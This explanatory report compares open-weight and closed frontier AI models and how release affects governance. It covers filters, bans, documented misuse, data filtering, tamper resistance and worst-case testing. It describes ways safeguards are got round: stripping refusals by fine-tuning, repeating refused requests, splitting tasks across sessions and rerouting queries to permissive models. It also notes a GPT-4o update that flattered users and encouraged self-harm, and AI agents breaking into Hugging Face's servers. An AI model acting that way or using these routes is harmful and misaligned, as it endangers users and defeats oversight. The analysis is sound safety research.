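# Open-weight and closed frontier AI models: how release, country and competition affect their governance

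## What open-weight release is and what governing a frontier model involves

An open-weight AI model has weights, the numbers set during training, that anyone can download. A closed model stays on servers its developer controls, and people can use it only through an app or a programming interface. Frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time, include both kinds. The choice between them affects who can use, change or stop a model. Companies and researchers disagree about how freely developers should publish model weights.

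### Weights, training and fine-tuning

Today's general-purpose models are neural networks, in which data passes through layers of connected units. Each weight sets how strongly one unit acts on another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how the weights get their values. In pre-training, the developer feeds the network billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or audio, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network makes a mistake. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, the developer refines the model using examples of good answers and rewards for desirable outputs, and trains it to refuse harmful requests. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

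Training a model produces a file of numbers. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model with 816 billion parameters, nearly all of them weights. At one byte each, they would fill about 816 gigabytes, and Meta runs the model on two Apple desktop computers with up to 512 gigabytes of memory each. Anyone who has the file can run the model without asking the developer, and can continue training it.

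That further training is called fine-tuning, and it needs far less data and computing power than the original run. A hospital might fine-tune a model to write medical notes, or a university might adapt one to a minority language. Fine-tuning can also undo the training that made the model refuse harmful requests.

When someone uses a model through an interface such as ChatGPT, their question goes to a server, where software can screen the question before the model answers and screen the answer before sending it back. The user receives the text, not the weights. The company running the service can keep a record, replace the model overnight or close the account. When somebody runs downloaded weights, the computation and any screening happen on that person's own hardware, where the developer can't see them.

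Many users of open-weight models pay a hosting company to run them instead of downloading the weights, because the largest models need expensive machines. Together AI and Fireworks AI, for example, both host Muse Spark Open. A host can filter and monitor use much as a closed developer does, but a customer who dislikes its rules can move to another host or download the weights.

### From fully closed to fully open

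Release is a matter of degree. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) distinguishes six levels of access, from systems that only the developer can access to systems whose components are all public. The table follows a later, seven-step version from Bengio and colleagues, with an example from Solaiman in the last row.

| Release option | What outsiders can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
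| Fully closed | Nothing | Flamingo (Google) |
| Hosted access | Use the model through one particular app or website | Midjourney v7 |
| Programming interface (API) | Send requests from their own software | Claude 4 (Anthropic) |
| API with fine-tuning | Also adapt the model to their own needs through the interface | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |
| Open weights | Download, run and alter the model | Llama 4 (Meta), DeepSeek-R1 |
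| Weights, data and code, with use restrictions | Also study the training process, within the licence | BLOOM (BigScience) |
| Fully open | The same, without use restrictions | GPT-J (EleutherAI) |

Across these levels, a developer can also gate access, deciding person by person who gets in. It can also stage a release, giving access to selected users first and publishing the weights later, if at all. Gating works best on the developer's own servers. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) calls this arrangement "structured access", in which a controlled interface lets the developer enforce its rules, monitor use and revoke permission. Solaiman pointed out that gated downloads are more likely to leak because approved researchers can pass the files on. A developer can open a closed model at any time, but it cannot recall copies of the weights that others already hold.

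"Open-weight" and "open-source" have different meanings, although news reports often use them interchangeably. Open-source software comes with its source code and with permission to use, change and redistribute it. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, observe that many "open" AI releases leave out the training data or the full code, so outsiders can alter the model but cannot rebuild it. Research papers have also used the terms inconsistently. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), for example, applied "open-source" to both freely downloadable models and fully open ones.

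Licences also differ. Amazon lets anyone modify and redistribute its Ergo model, even commercially, but Business Standard's *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model* notes that users must follow an acceptable use policy. The Chinese developer Z.ai requires any company with annual revenue above $10 billion to pass a security review before it sells access to the GLM-5.3 model, according to *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), a report on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网. Such terms are hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes, which their licence forbade. For governance, therefore, it matters more that people can download the weights than what the licence permits.

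### Risks, tasks and safeguards

Governing a frontier model means limiting several risks. Misuse is the deliberate use of a model to cause harm, such as to carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. Accidents are unintended harms, as when a flaw in a widely used model spreads to the products that companies build on it. Loss of control is a scenario in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Concentrated power is the danger that the few organisations able to build such systems gain outsized influence over everyone else.

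Publishing weights affects these in different ways. For Solaiman, the central tension in release decisions is that openness spreads power while closedness can limit harm. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says countries share an interest in addressing the misuse of open-weight models, because the risks cross borders and nobody can undo a release. It lists loss of control as a separate priority. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) leave loss of control out of their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than closed release does. They promise to add it if such evidence appears. However, a lack of evidence is weaker than a finding of no effect, and three of the framework's eight contributors work for Z.ai, which publishes weights.

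The practical work comes down to six tasks:

- Testing before release establishes what a model can do in dangerous fields such as hacking and biology, and whether its safeguards survive attack. Red teams search for ways to make the model misbehave. Uplift studies compare how well people perform a task with the model and without it. The developer should decide beforehand which results would stop a release.
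- Safeguards make it harder to turn a dangerous ability into actual harm.
- Monitoring means watching for abuse once people are using the model. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes a case in which Anthropic found users working with Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. The company banned and reported the accounts and used the findings to improve its safeguards.
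- Incident response covers repairing, restricting or withdrawing a model after something has gone wrong.
- Assigning responsibility settles who answers for harm: the developer, the host, the firm that built a product on the model, or the user. Bengio and colleagues consider the answer unclear where someone has modified an open-weight model for harmful purposes.
- Guarding the weights protects an unpublished model from thieves and leaks. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the best-resourced attackers. For an open-weight developer, this task ends on the day of release.

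Tse and colleagues describe much the same work as a cycle. A developer identifies risks, sets thresholds for unacceptable risk, analyses the model, compares the results with the thresholds, reduces the remaining risks, and assigns oversight of the whole process. They wrote a separate version for open weights because many protocols in their earlier framework with Shanghai AI Lab depend on the developer still being able to restrict access, monitor users or roll back a release.

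Safeguards can apply to the model or to the system around it. A model-level safeguard is a protection trained into the weights, such as a learned tendency to refuse requests for a nerve agent recipe. A system-level safeguard operates outside the model, such as a filter on users' questions or the model's answers, an identity check, usage monitoring or an account ban. GPT-5, for instance, is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines models with an interface, web access and content processing.

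A downloaded model comes with only its model-level safeguards. Whoever deploys it can build new protections around it, and many businesses have reasons to, but a malicious user will not. These outer protections matter more once models act as agents, running code and opening files on their own. In *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* (Hall, 2026), Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, says that safety increasingly depends on the permissions an agent receives and on whether it runs in an isolated environment.

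### From GPT-2 to gpt-oss

The modern argument about release began in 2019, when OpenAI published its language model GPT-2 in four sizes, smallest first, over nine months while studying possible harms with outside partners. The approach divided researchers. By Solaiman's count of releases up to 2022, large companies later tended to keep their more powerful language models closed, while models with fewer than six billion parameters were more often open.

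Staged release did not always keep a model's weights restricted. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service before it planned to publish the weights, and the weights leaked 12 days later. In early 2023 Meta offered the weights of LLaMA, a family of language models, to approved researchers. Within about a week of the announcement, someone had posted a copy for anyone to download. That July, Meta released the successor, Llama 2, for general download under its own licence.

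In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, an open-weight model that performed comparably to OpenAI's closed o1 on several benchmarks. That August, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Before release, it fine-tuned versions of them for harmful purposes to see how dangerous an attacker could make them. OpenAI reported that these versions stayed below its threshold for high capability.

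### Who publishes weights in late 2026

Chinese developers publish most of the strongest open-weight models. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026. A month later it led the open-weight field and was about three months behind the closed frontier, by the measure in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). Other strong Chinese open-weight models include Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Alibaba's Qwen family. These models are also widely used outside China. Hall cites a Mozilla report that seven of the ten most-used models on the marketplace OpenRouter in August were Chinese and open-weight.

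GLM-5.3 also shows that a developer committed to openness may delay releasing a model's weights. Z.ai presented the model on August 14 but held the weights back. According to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), the model had become better at finding security flaws than the company had planned, and it scored 54.4 on ExploitBench, a test of hacking skill, compared with 24.4 for its predecessor. Vetted security partners examined the model first. Z.ai then gave wider access through an interface and released the weights on August 28.

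The leading American developers mostly keep their best models closed. Anthropic publishes no weights for Claude, while OpenAI and Google offer some open-weight models alongside closed flagships. Meta turned away from its open Llama line in April 2026. In October it announced two closed frontier models, Wonder and Wonder Full, and three days later it published Muse Spark Open (ETV Bharat, *Meta Unveils New Open-Weight AI Model To Rival Chinese Competition*, 2026). Meta gave the open model additional safety training because its weights would be public. On December 1 Amazon released Ergo, which Raschka ranks first among American open-weight models. The comparison table in Amazon's *Introducing Amazon Ergo* (2026) also lists open-weight models from outside the United States, including Mistral Large 4 from the French company Mistral.

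### Release type, country and competition

This pattern makes it easy to confuse the effects of open weights with the effects of the developer's country. If Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5.2 differ in safety, comparing them can't show why, because one has public weights and a Chinese developer while the other has closed weights and an American one. Talking about "China's open models" as a single problem confuses the two factors in the same way.

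Two other pairs are more useful to compare. Wonder and Muse Spark Open both come from Meta and fall under the same country's laws, so a difference in how Meta can govern them is probably due to release type. Ergo and Kimi K3.1 Pro both have public weights, so a difference between them is more likely to reflect their developers and countries. Both comparisons are imperfect because the models also differ in capability.

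Competition is a separate issue because it can put pressure on developers in any country, whatever their release policy. The fear is a race to the bottom, in which each developer puts less effort into safety because its rivals do or might. In August, Z.ai let its announced release date pass while it finished its safety work, which is a small piece of evidence against the crudest version of that fear. But the delay lasted only two weeks, and customers could already use the model through an interface for part of that time.

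## Which controls a developer loses when it publishes the weights

Most of a closed developer's power over how people use its model comes from running the model on its own servers. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that filters, monitoring and bans all require control over access, so nobody can apply them to every copy of a model whose weights are public. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) places the critical boundary where anyone can download the weights, because release is irreversible beyond that point.

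The table compares seven controls. Its last column covers hosts and download platforms, the sites that distribute the files. Hugging Face is both.

| Control | In a closed service | After publication | What a host or download platform can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering requests | Software screens questions and answers | Users can run the model without a filter | A host can add its own filter |
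| Monitoring use | The developer searches its records for abuse | The developer sees only the use of its own service | A host can monitor its customers; a platform sees only downloads |
| Banning accounts | The developer cuts a user off | A ban does not affect anyone who has a copy | A host can ban a customer, who can go to another host |
| Checking identity | The developer decides who gets in, and to which features | One check at download, at most | A host can vet customers; a platform can require an application |
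| Fixing faults | A change reaches every user at once | Users choose whether to install a corrected version | A host can switch versions; a platform can post a warning |
| Withdrawing the model | The developer turns it off | Existing copies keep working | Both can remove their own copy |
| Marking output | The developer adds a label or hidden signal | Users can leave the mark out | A host can mark what it generates |

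### Filters and monitoring

A filter is usually a classifier, a program trained to recognise one kind of content, such as instructions for growing a dangerous virus. Filters also block some legitimate requests. CBS News reported that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, Hugging Face used open-weight models to investigate because the safeguards on Claude Opus and Fable had misclassified its reverse engineering as an attack. Downloaded weights don't include these filters, which helps both investigators and attackers. The model's own trained refusals remain, but people who hold the weights can often remove them. Even without removing them, AISI's testers got DeepSeek's V4-Pro to do hacking tasks it had refused by repeating the request a few times.

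Monitoring can reveal a pattern that isn't visible in any single request. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group in northern Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Its members concealed the purpose and spread the work over many sessions. Claude's safeguards blocked many of their requests, but not all. Anthropic's investigators identified the group and banned its accounts, but the group had already built a simulation toolkit that works offline and without Claude.

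Monitoring how people use a model reduces their privacy. AISI counts private hosting, in which no data returns to the model's provider, among the real benefits of open weights. It lets a hospital process patients' notes on its own machines without showing them to an AI company, but it also lets a criminal keep a project private.

### Bans and identity checks

Anthropic (2026) reports in its Transparency Hub that it banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, up from the 1.45 million it reported for the previous six months. The company also bans people for breaches such as using Claude from a country where it offers no service, so the increase does not measure dangerous use. Users filed 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026, and 42,000 succeeded.

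A banned user can open another account, so bans depend on identity checks. Attackers get round those checks with false names, resellers and stolen credentials. Anthropic found that one extortionist had used a victim's API key, the code that lets a customer's software reach the model, for about three weeks.

Identity checks also let a developer give trusted users abilities that it withholds from everyone else. Anthropic argues that a filter cannot reliably distinguish a vaccine researcher from a weapons researcher when both ask the same technical question. It concludes that only vetted users should get the most advanced biological abilities. A developer loses this option when it publishes the weights. It can still let selected partners examine the model first, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3, but after publication everyone has access to the same model.

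### Fixes, withdrawal and marking

Closed developers regularly retire models. When Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4, its users, including a bird flu researcher whom the company later banned, had to move to something else. An open-weight developer can publish a better version and recommend it, but the old one stays in use for as long as anybody wants it. Users often have good reasons to keep it. AISI notes that open weights give them a dependable base that no provider can change or discontinue. A business does not have to rebuild its product because a supplier has replaced the model. But a model with a dangerous flaw can also stay in use after its developer has published a better one.

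Withdrawing a model can fail when other people keep copies, as happened with image models in 2025. That May, the sharing site Civitai, under pressure from payment processors, announced a ban on models that reproduce the likeness of real people. Many users had made nonconsensual pornography with them. Volunteers began saving the models before the deletions, and 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* later found more than 5,000 on Hugging Face under names such as "Test model". The volunteers had also built a website where people could look up a deleted model and find its new address. Frontier models are much larger files, so keeping spare copies costs more, but companies and universities in many countries already keep copies for ordinary work.

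Marking helps people trace a text or picture to the model that produced it. A developer can attach a label to an image file, or adjust the model's choice of words so that a detector finds a statistical pattern in a long enough passage. The program that runs the model usually adds the mark, so someone with the weights can avoid it by using a different program. Researchers have tried training marks into the weights, but later fine-tuning may weaken them. Marking is the least secure of the seven controls even in a closed service, because a user can paraphrase the text or crop the picture.

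### One misuse attempt in both settings

Suppose a criminal wants help writing software that locks a clinic's files until the clinic pays a ransom.

With a closed model, the criminal first needs an account, and perhaps a payment card. The first request is blunt, so the filter blocks it or the model refuses. The criminal then breaks the job into innocent-looking pieces and gets answers to some of them. After a few days, the combination of requests sets off an alert, and an investigator at the company reads the conversations. The company bans the account, looks for others with the same payment details, and may warn the police or other developers. It can also adjust its filter to hinder the next person who tries the same approach. The criminal may well return under another name, but each step has taken time and left evidence.

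With an open-weight model, the criminal downloads a file. If the model refuses a request, the criminal can download an altered version. CBS News found that Hugging Face listed more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated", which describes models whose refusals somebody has removed. Once the criminal has the file, no company sees the requests or has an account to ban. The clinic may be the first outsider to learn about the project. Even if the developer makes its next model refuse more firmly, the criminal can keep using the old one.

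A criminal without a powerful enough computer might use a company that hosts the model. The criminal would again need an account, leave records and risk a ban, but these controls would depend on the host's rules and diligence rather than the developer's.

### What monitoring of closed services has caught

In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed five cases in which scientists had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. It did not claim that any of the scientists intended harm. Much of biology is dual-use, meaning the same experiment can help a vaccine developer or a weapons programme.

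The first case began in May, when a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants proposed to alter the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, in ways that affect how it spreads and evades immunity. They planned to do the work at a military research institute. Anthropic's investigators connected the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries the company does not serve. The investigators banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and informed governments and other AI developers. The operator returned within days. The platform's developer then changed the software to send biology questions to other, more permissive models.

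Filters had mixed success in the remaining cases:

- A researcher planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. The filters confined this work to Anthropic's weakest models, and the company judges that they gave limited help.
- A customer of a reseller had Claude Opus 5 draft an entire grant application on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. It took about an hour. The filters let it through because the stated aim was to weaken the virus.
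- Two projects on venoms and toxins went largely unhindered. Anthropic had designed its filter to keep novices from known weapons, and these researchers were working on new compounds.

This is good evidence that a closed developer can find and interrupt suspicious work, but weaker evidence that it prevents harm, since the first group kept going and nobody knows whether the others would have hurt anyone. Anthropic did not name the countries, the institutions or most of the biological agents, so outsiders can't check its judgement. When it reviewed 30 days of activity associated with adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

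On October 8, 2026, OpenAI banned propaganda operations, including one by a Russian group that had set up a fake research centre in Latin America to turn opinion against Ukraine and influence local politics. KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that the group used ChatGPT mostly to write progress reports for its superiors. In one report, members described posing as an education authority in Peru and tricking schools into holding events about Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis. Polish media covered one event, and a Polish member of the European Parliament responded. OpenAI warned that the operators' claims about their impact were not necessarily accurate, according to Qazinform's *OpenAI disrupts Russian, Iranian AI-enabled influence operations*.

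AI had produced only a minority of the Russian group's fake material. The paperwork helped expose the operation, so monitoring can reveal an operation that didn't need the model.

The Iranian operation relied more heavily on ChatGPT. It invented seven journalists and placed almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Says It Shut Down Russian, Iranian Propaganda Networks Using ChatGPT*, the earliest article OpenAI found dates from July 2025 and the latest from October 2026. The operation had therefore been publishing for more than a year before OpenAI announced the ban.

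### Documented misuse of open-weight models

Some propagandists have chosen models that no AI company can switch off. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* describes a Russian influence network that generates articles with self-hosted models based on Meta's Llama 3. In a fuller account, Recorded Future (2025) identified two uncensored versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 as the models the network likely used.

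Hackers have also used open-weight models through a host. In 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team found malicious software called LAMEHUG in emails to government bodies. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the software used Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model from Alibaba, to write commands for the infected computer, and that it reached the model through Hugging Face's interface. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking methods, links LAMEHUG to the Russian group APT28 and lists its purpose as collecting documents and system information. Because the requests passed through Hugging Face's servers, the company could in principle have noticed them.

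The most direct evidence of what users ask for comes from image editing. For *Unmoderated by Design*, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) set up image-editing demos on Hugging Face that recorded visitors' requests and returned an error message instead of a picture. In one week they collected 1,081 distinct requests, of which 73% were sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83% were to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the uploaded picture, and 6.7% targeted a minor. These figures cover only visitors to a few free demos, so they don't measure how often open-weight models in general are misused.

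### Why the two records cannot be compared

Anthropic and OpenAI found their cases by examining activity on their own services. Most cases involving open-weight models come to light when an outsider finds traces, such as malware on a victim's computer or articles on a fake news site. Misuse goes unrecorded when it leaves no such traces or nobody recognises the ones it leaves. The short list of open-weight cases therefore doesn't establish whether misuse is rare or common.

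Investigators may not be able to tell which model an attacker used, even after studying the attack closely. In July 2026 the security company Sysdig described an extortion attack that an AI agent had carried out from start to finish. Help Net Security's *JadePuffer returns with ransomware built to target AI models and infrastructure* (2026) reports that the researchers inferred the agent's role from plain-language comments in the code and from how fast the agent corrected its own failures. Those clues point to a language model, but they don't show whether its weights were open or closed.

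Anthropic came across part of the missing record by accident. It says that Moonshot secretly forwarded requests to Claude from some customers who believed they were using Kimi. One of these customers, whom Anthropic considers likely to be affiliated with the Chinese military, was analysing surveillance camera data about a single person. The public knows about this use of "Kimi" only because the requests reached Anthropic, which monitors requests and publishes what it finds.

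Closed developers' records of misuse are also incomplete. Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable and says they are not typical. Attackers increasingly combine several models, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), and each company then sees only part of the operation. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a Russian group that resumed work after OpenAI had exposed it a year earlier, and that also tried to make videos with other companies' tools. Anthropic found a China-based defence researcher using both Claude and a model on an internal network to build software for targeting air defences, and banned the researcher from Claude, but the ban did not affect the other model.

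Özcan and colleagues argue that the absence of widespread catastrophic misuse so far should not count as evidence that open-weight models are safe. They are right, but that absence also doesn't show that open-weight models already cause more harm than closed ones. Settling the question would require better evidence from victims and investigators, including which model the attacker used.

### What hosts and download platforms add

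Hosts can filter and monitor requests, but they do not always do so. Bouchaud and Semenzin also examined popular demos on Hugging Face, up to 100 for each of 14 tasks, and used a language model to review the code of those that produced images or video. They found output checks in 3% of the demos and input checks in none. This method would miss any moderation outside a demo's code, and free demos built by volunteers may differ a good deal from commercial hosts such as Together AI.

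Download platforms can refuse to list a model, attach a warning or make people apply for access, but they don't see what happens after the download. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) explains that even the listing decision is difficult, because a model can contain harmful content and also be an open-ended tool with many legitimate uses. Platforms often act only after a complaint. When journalists sent Hugging Face links to models for making sexual deepfakes, it removed some and left others up, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*.

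A platform could search more actively for uncensored models. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of uncensored models in cybercrime, maps which models on Hugging Face derive from which other models and datasets. Its method uses a few known uncensored models to predict which others are uncensored. Removing these models from the platform would make them harder to find, but people would still have the copies they already downloaded.

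Developers of closed models can also give up some control without publishing the weights. Some let customers fine-tune a model, and a customer could supply examples that weaken its refusals. The developer still holds the altered model, so it can inspect the examples, keep its filters in place and delete the model. Some business customers also have agreements that the provider will not retain their requests. The platform in the chikungunya case used a service with such an agreement to hide its content.

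Hardware costs also narrow the contrast between open and closed models, because they lead many users of the largest open models to rely on hosting companies. Hosted access is cheap enough that most of these users have little reason to run the model themselves. AISI estimated that one long simulated cyberattack with DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $1.19 at the developer's advertised prices, compared with about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5. A determined attacker can still rent machines from a cloud company and install the model there, and the cloud company would normally see the customer's account but not the requests. Smaller models can run without rented machines. The Llama 3 versions that Recorded Future linked to the Russian network have 8 billion parameters, few enough to run on a good laptop.

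## What can be done before weights are published

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model it released that August, because it does not control the copies others have downloaded. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison and puts the open model's downloads from Hugging Face at more than three million a month. A developer that plans to publish weights therefore has to find such faults before release.

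Before publishing a model's weights, a developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data, train the model so that its safeguards are hard to remove, test how dangerous an attacker could make it, and give a few trusted users access first. Filtering and tamper resistance change the weights, so every copy carries their effect. Testing and staged release help only if the developer is prepared to change its plans based on what it learns.

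### Filtering the training data

A model that refuses to explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen may still contain that information, and fine-tuning can bring it out. Filtering is meant to keep the model from learning the information by removing relevant documents from the pre-training text. Tse and colleagues rate this among the most durable defences, because nobody can reactivate an ability that the model never had.

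The main experiment is *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues. They trained a set of language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The models differed in whether, and how strictly, the researchers had filtered the training data to remove biology that could help someone make a weapon. A keyword search picked out suspect documents, and a small classifier then decided which of those to drop. Running the classifier only on suspect documents reduced the computing power needed. The researchers estimate that filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

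On multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, the filtered models did little better than guessing, while their scores on unrelated subjects stayed about the same. The researchers then attacked the models by training them on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, over as many as 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models whose safeguards came from post-training. That is a large improvement, because a small number of harmful examples can undo ordinary refusal training.

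How far this result carries over to a frontier model is uncertain. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as the model in the experiment, and developers train models of that size on trillions of tokens. A larger model may also learn more from the few documents that a filter misses, which Casper and colleagues list as an open question. The experiment also showed that a filtered model could still use dangerous information given in the prompt, so an attacker who has the right papers, or who connects the model to a search tool, can supply some of what the filter removed. A novice who doesn't know which papers to look for gets less help.

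The *Deep Ignorance* filter removed many harmless documents along with the dangerous ones. A developer may also discover only at the end of a long training run that its filter didn't work, and may then have to pay to train the model again from the beginning.

Filtering training data works better against some kinds of harm than others. Casper and colleagues, some of whom also worked on *Deep Ignorance*, conclude that removing whole fields of science or engineering can build durable safeguards, but that removing toxic language, examples of compliance with harmful requests, or a very narrow scientific topic does not. This is probably partly because a model needs a lot of text to learn a field but only a few examples to pick up a habit. Results are mixed even in biology, where OpenAI's researchers found one form of filtering ineffective when they applied it to gpt-oss. Developers rarely publish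 how much data they removed or how much computing power they used to remove it, so outsiders can't tell why one filter works and another fails.

Hacking is harder still to filter, because attackers and defenders need the same knowledge. Moonshot tried it with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), the company removed cyberattack material from training, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the new one kept about five-sixths of its improvement despite the filtering. Breaking into software depends in large part on general skill at reading and writing code, which is also what customers buy these models for. A filter strict enough to bring the score back to 33% might make the model one that few programmers would want. Someone with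 the weights could also fine-tune the model on the kind of material Moonshot removed, which might raise its score above 81%.

Filtering pre-training text can't prevent abilities that a model acquires later. Z.ai's model card for GLM-5.3 attributes every gain over GLM-5.2 to post-training, since the two share a base model. In this kind of post-training, the model earns rewards for completing tasks in simulated workspaces, so it can get better at hacking without reading new text about it. To limit that, a developer has to choose the training tasks as carefully as the pre-training text.

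### Tamper resistance

Tamper-resistance researchers start with a finished or nearly finished model and try to make its safeguards survive deliberate changes to the weights. Ideally, removing the safeguards would cost an attacker about as much as training a comparable model from scratch, so publishing the weights would give the attacker little they couldn't already get.

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), by Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, tests one way to make safeguards harder to remove by fine-tuning. During training, the researchers repeatedly simulated an attacker fine-tuning the model for harm, then adjusted the original weights to make that attack less effective, while training the model to keep its ordinary abilities. They reported that the safeguards lasted through hundreds of steps of hostile fine-tuning.

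*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), by Qi, Wei and colleagues, later cast doubt on such results. It re-examined published defences and found that small changes to an attack could defeat protections that had seemed to hold. In some cases, running the same attack again from a different random starting point was enough. Testing a defence against a few attacks therefore does not show that it will withstand a real attacker, who can keep trying.

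Unlearning, which means training a model to lose knowledge it already has, has had similar trouble. Tse and colleagues cite research showing that current methods mostly hide the knowledge. Fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples undid some of the best methods. Even when unlearning succeeds, a capable model can often get the missing information from its prompt, as filtered models can.

Two newer ideas would let the developer withhold part of the model or the key needed to use it. One is to concentrate selected abilities in a separate part of the model during pre-training and leave that part out of the public release. Researchers have demonstrated this only in small models. The other is to encrypt some of the weights, or tie them to particular chips, so that the model can be run or modified only with an authorised key. Nobody has shown that this works at frontier scale, and a model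 that needs the developer's permission to run would lose much of what people value in open weights.

Tamper resistance would also benefit honest users. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can accidentally weaken a model's refusals, so a hospital that trains a model to write medical notes may unknowingly make it less safe. But the hospital also needs the fine-tuning to work, so a good safeguard has to block harmful fine-tuning and allow useful fine-tuning, although both use the same tools and sometimes similar data.

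Casper and colleagues describe 16 open technical problems in data curation, tamper-resistant training, tests that involve tampering, staged deployment, and tracing models after release. They acknowledge that an attacker with enough data and training can undo any model's safeguards, so the practical goal is to make this too difficult to be worthwhile. Defences need to deter skilled attackers in particular, because if one skilled team removes the safeguards and posts the result, everyone else can download it for free. A defence that stops thousands of amateurs but delays one expert by a week therefore protects the public for about a week, unless hosting sites find and remove the altered copy. A defence that costs the expert millions of dollars would be far more useful, but no published method has reliably achieved that on a frontier model.

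### Testing the worst case

If attackers can change a model, testing only the version that the developer plans to publish underestimates the danger. The developer also has to modify the model as a capable attacker would, then test what it can do.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), by Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, describes how, before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI trained versions of the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, the team collected tasks related to creating biological threats and rewarded the model for completing them with the help of a web browser. For hacking, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a prepared system to find a hidden piece of text.

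The team compared these versions with OpenAI's closed o3 model and with open-weight models that anyone could already download. The maliciously trained gpt-oss did worse than o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" level of risk in both fields. It may have been slightly more capable in biology than the existing open-weight models, but it wasn't a large advance. Both results contributed to the decision to publish. Three groups of outside experts reviewed the method, and OpenAI adopted many of their recommendations.

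The design has two strengths. OpenAI had more expertise and computing power than almost any attacker, so a weak result from its own team is reassuring. The team had also chosen o3 as its reference point beforehand, so it didn't have to decide after seeing the scores what would count as dangerous.

Still, the study estimates an upper limit on what attackers could do with the model and can't guarantee it. Attackers can keep working for years, with better training methods and tools than were available in August 2025. They may also pursue harms other than the two OpenAI tested. The method is also expensive because it requires a team that can run large-scale training and experts who can judge the results. A small developer may not be able to afford this, and a large one has to secure the dangerous version it creates.

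Tse and colleagues consider it necessary to test altered versions of a model before releasing its weights. They add that the gap between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them widens as models grow, so a developer can estimate the gap before training and consider it when choosing how large a model to build. They also want developers to test again whenever the data, post-training, tools or form of release changes. For example, GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, but its ExploitBench score is more than twice as high, so a safety assessment of GLM-5.2 would have been of little use for judging GLM-5.3.

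### A framework for deciding when to release

Test results don't tell a developer how much danger is too much. Companies that keep their models closed have set thresholds for this, such as OpenAI's "High" level. In November 2026 Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation that works on AI safety, and Z.ai proposed a version for open weights. Their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* sets thresholds by considering four things together:

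- Deployment environment: where people run the model, for what, and under whose oversight. Once the weights are public, this can be almost anywhere.
- Threat source: who or what could cause harm, including malicious users, careless ones and faults in the model.
- Enabling capability: what the model can do without added safeguards. For open weights, this means the most that a well-resourced team could get out of it by fine-tuning.
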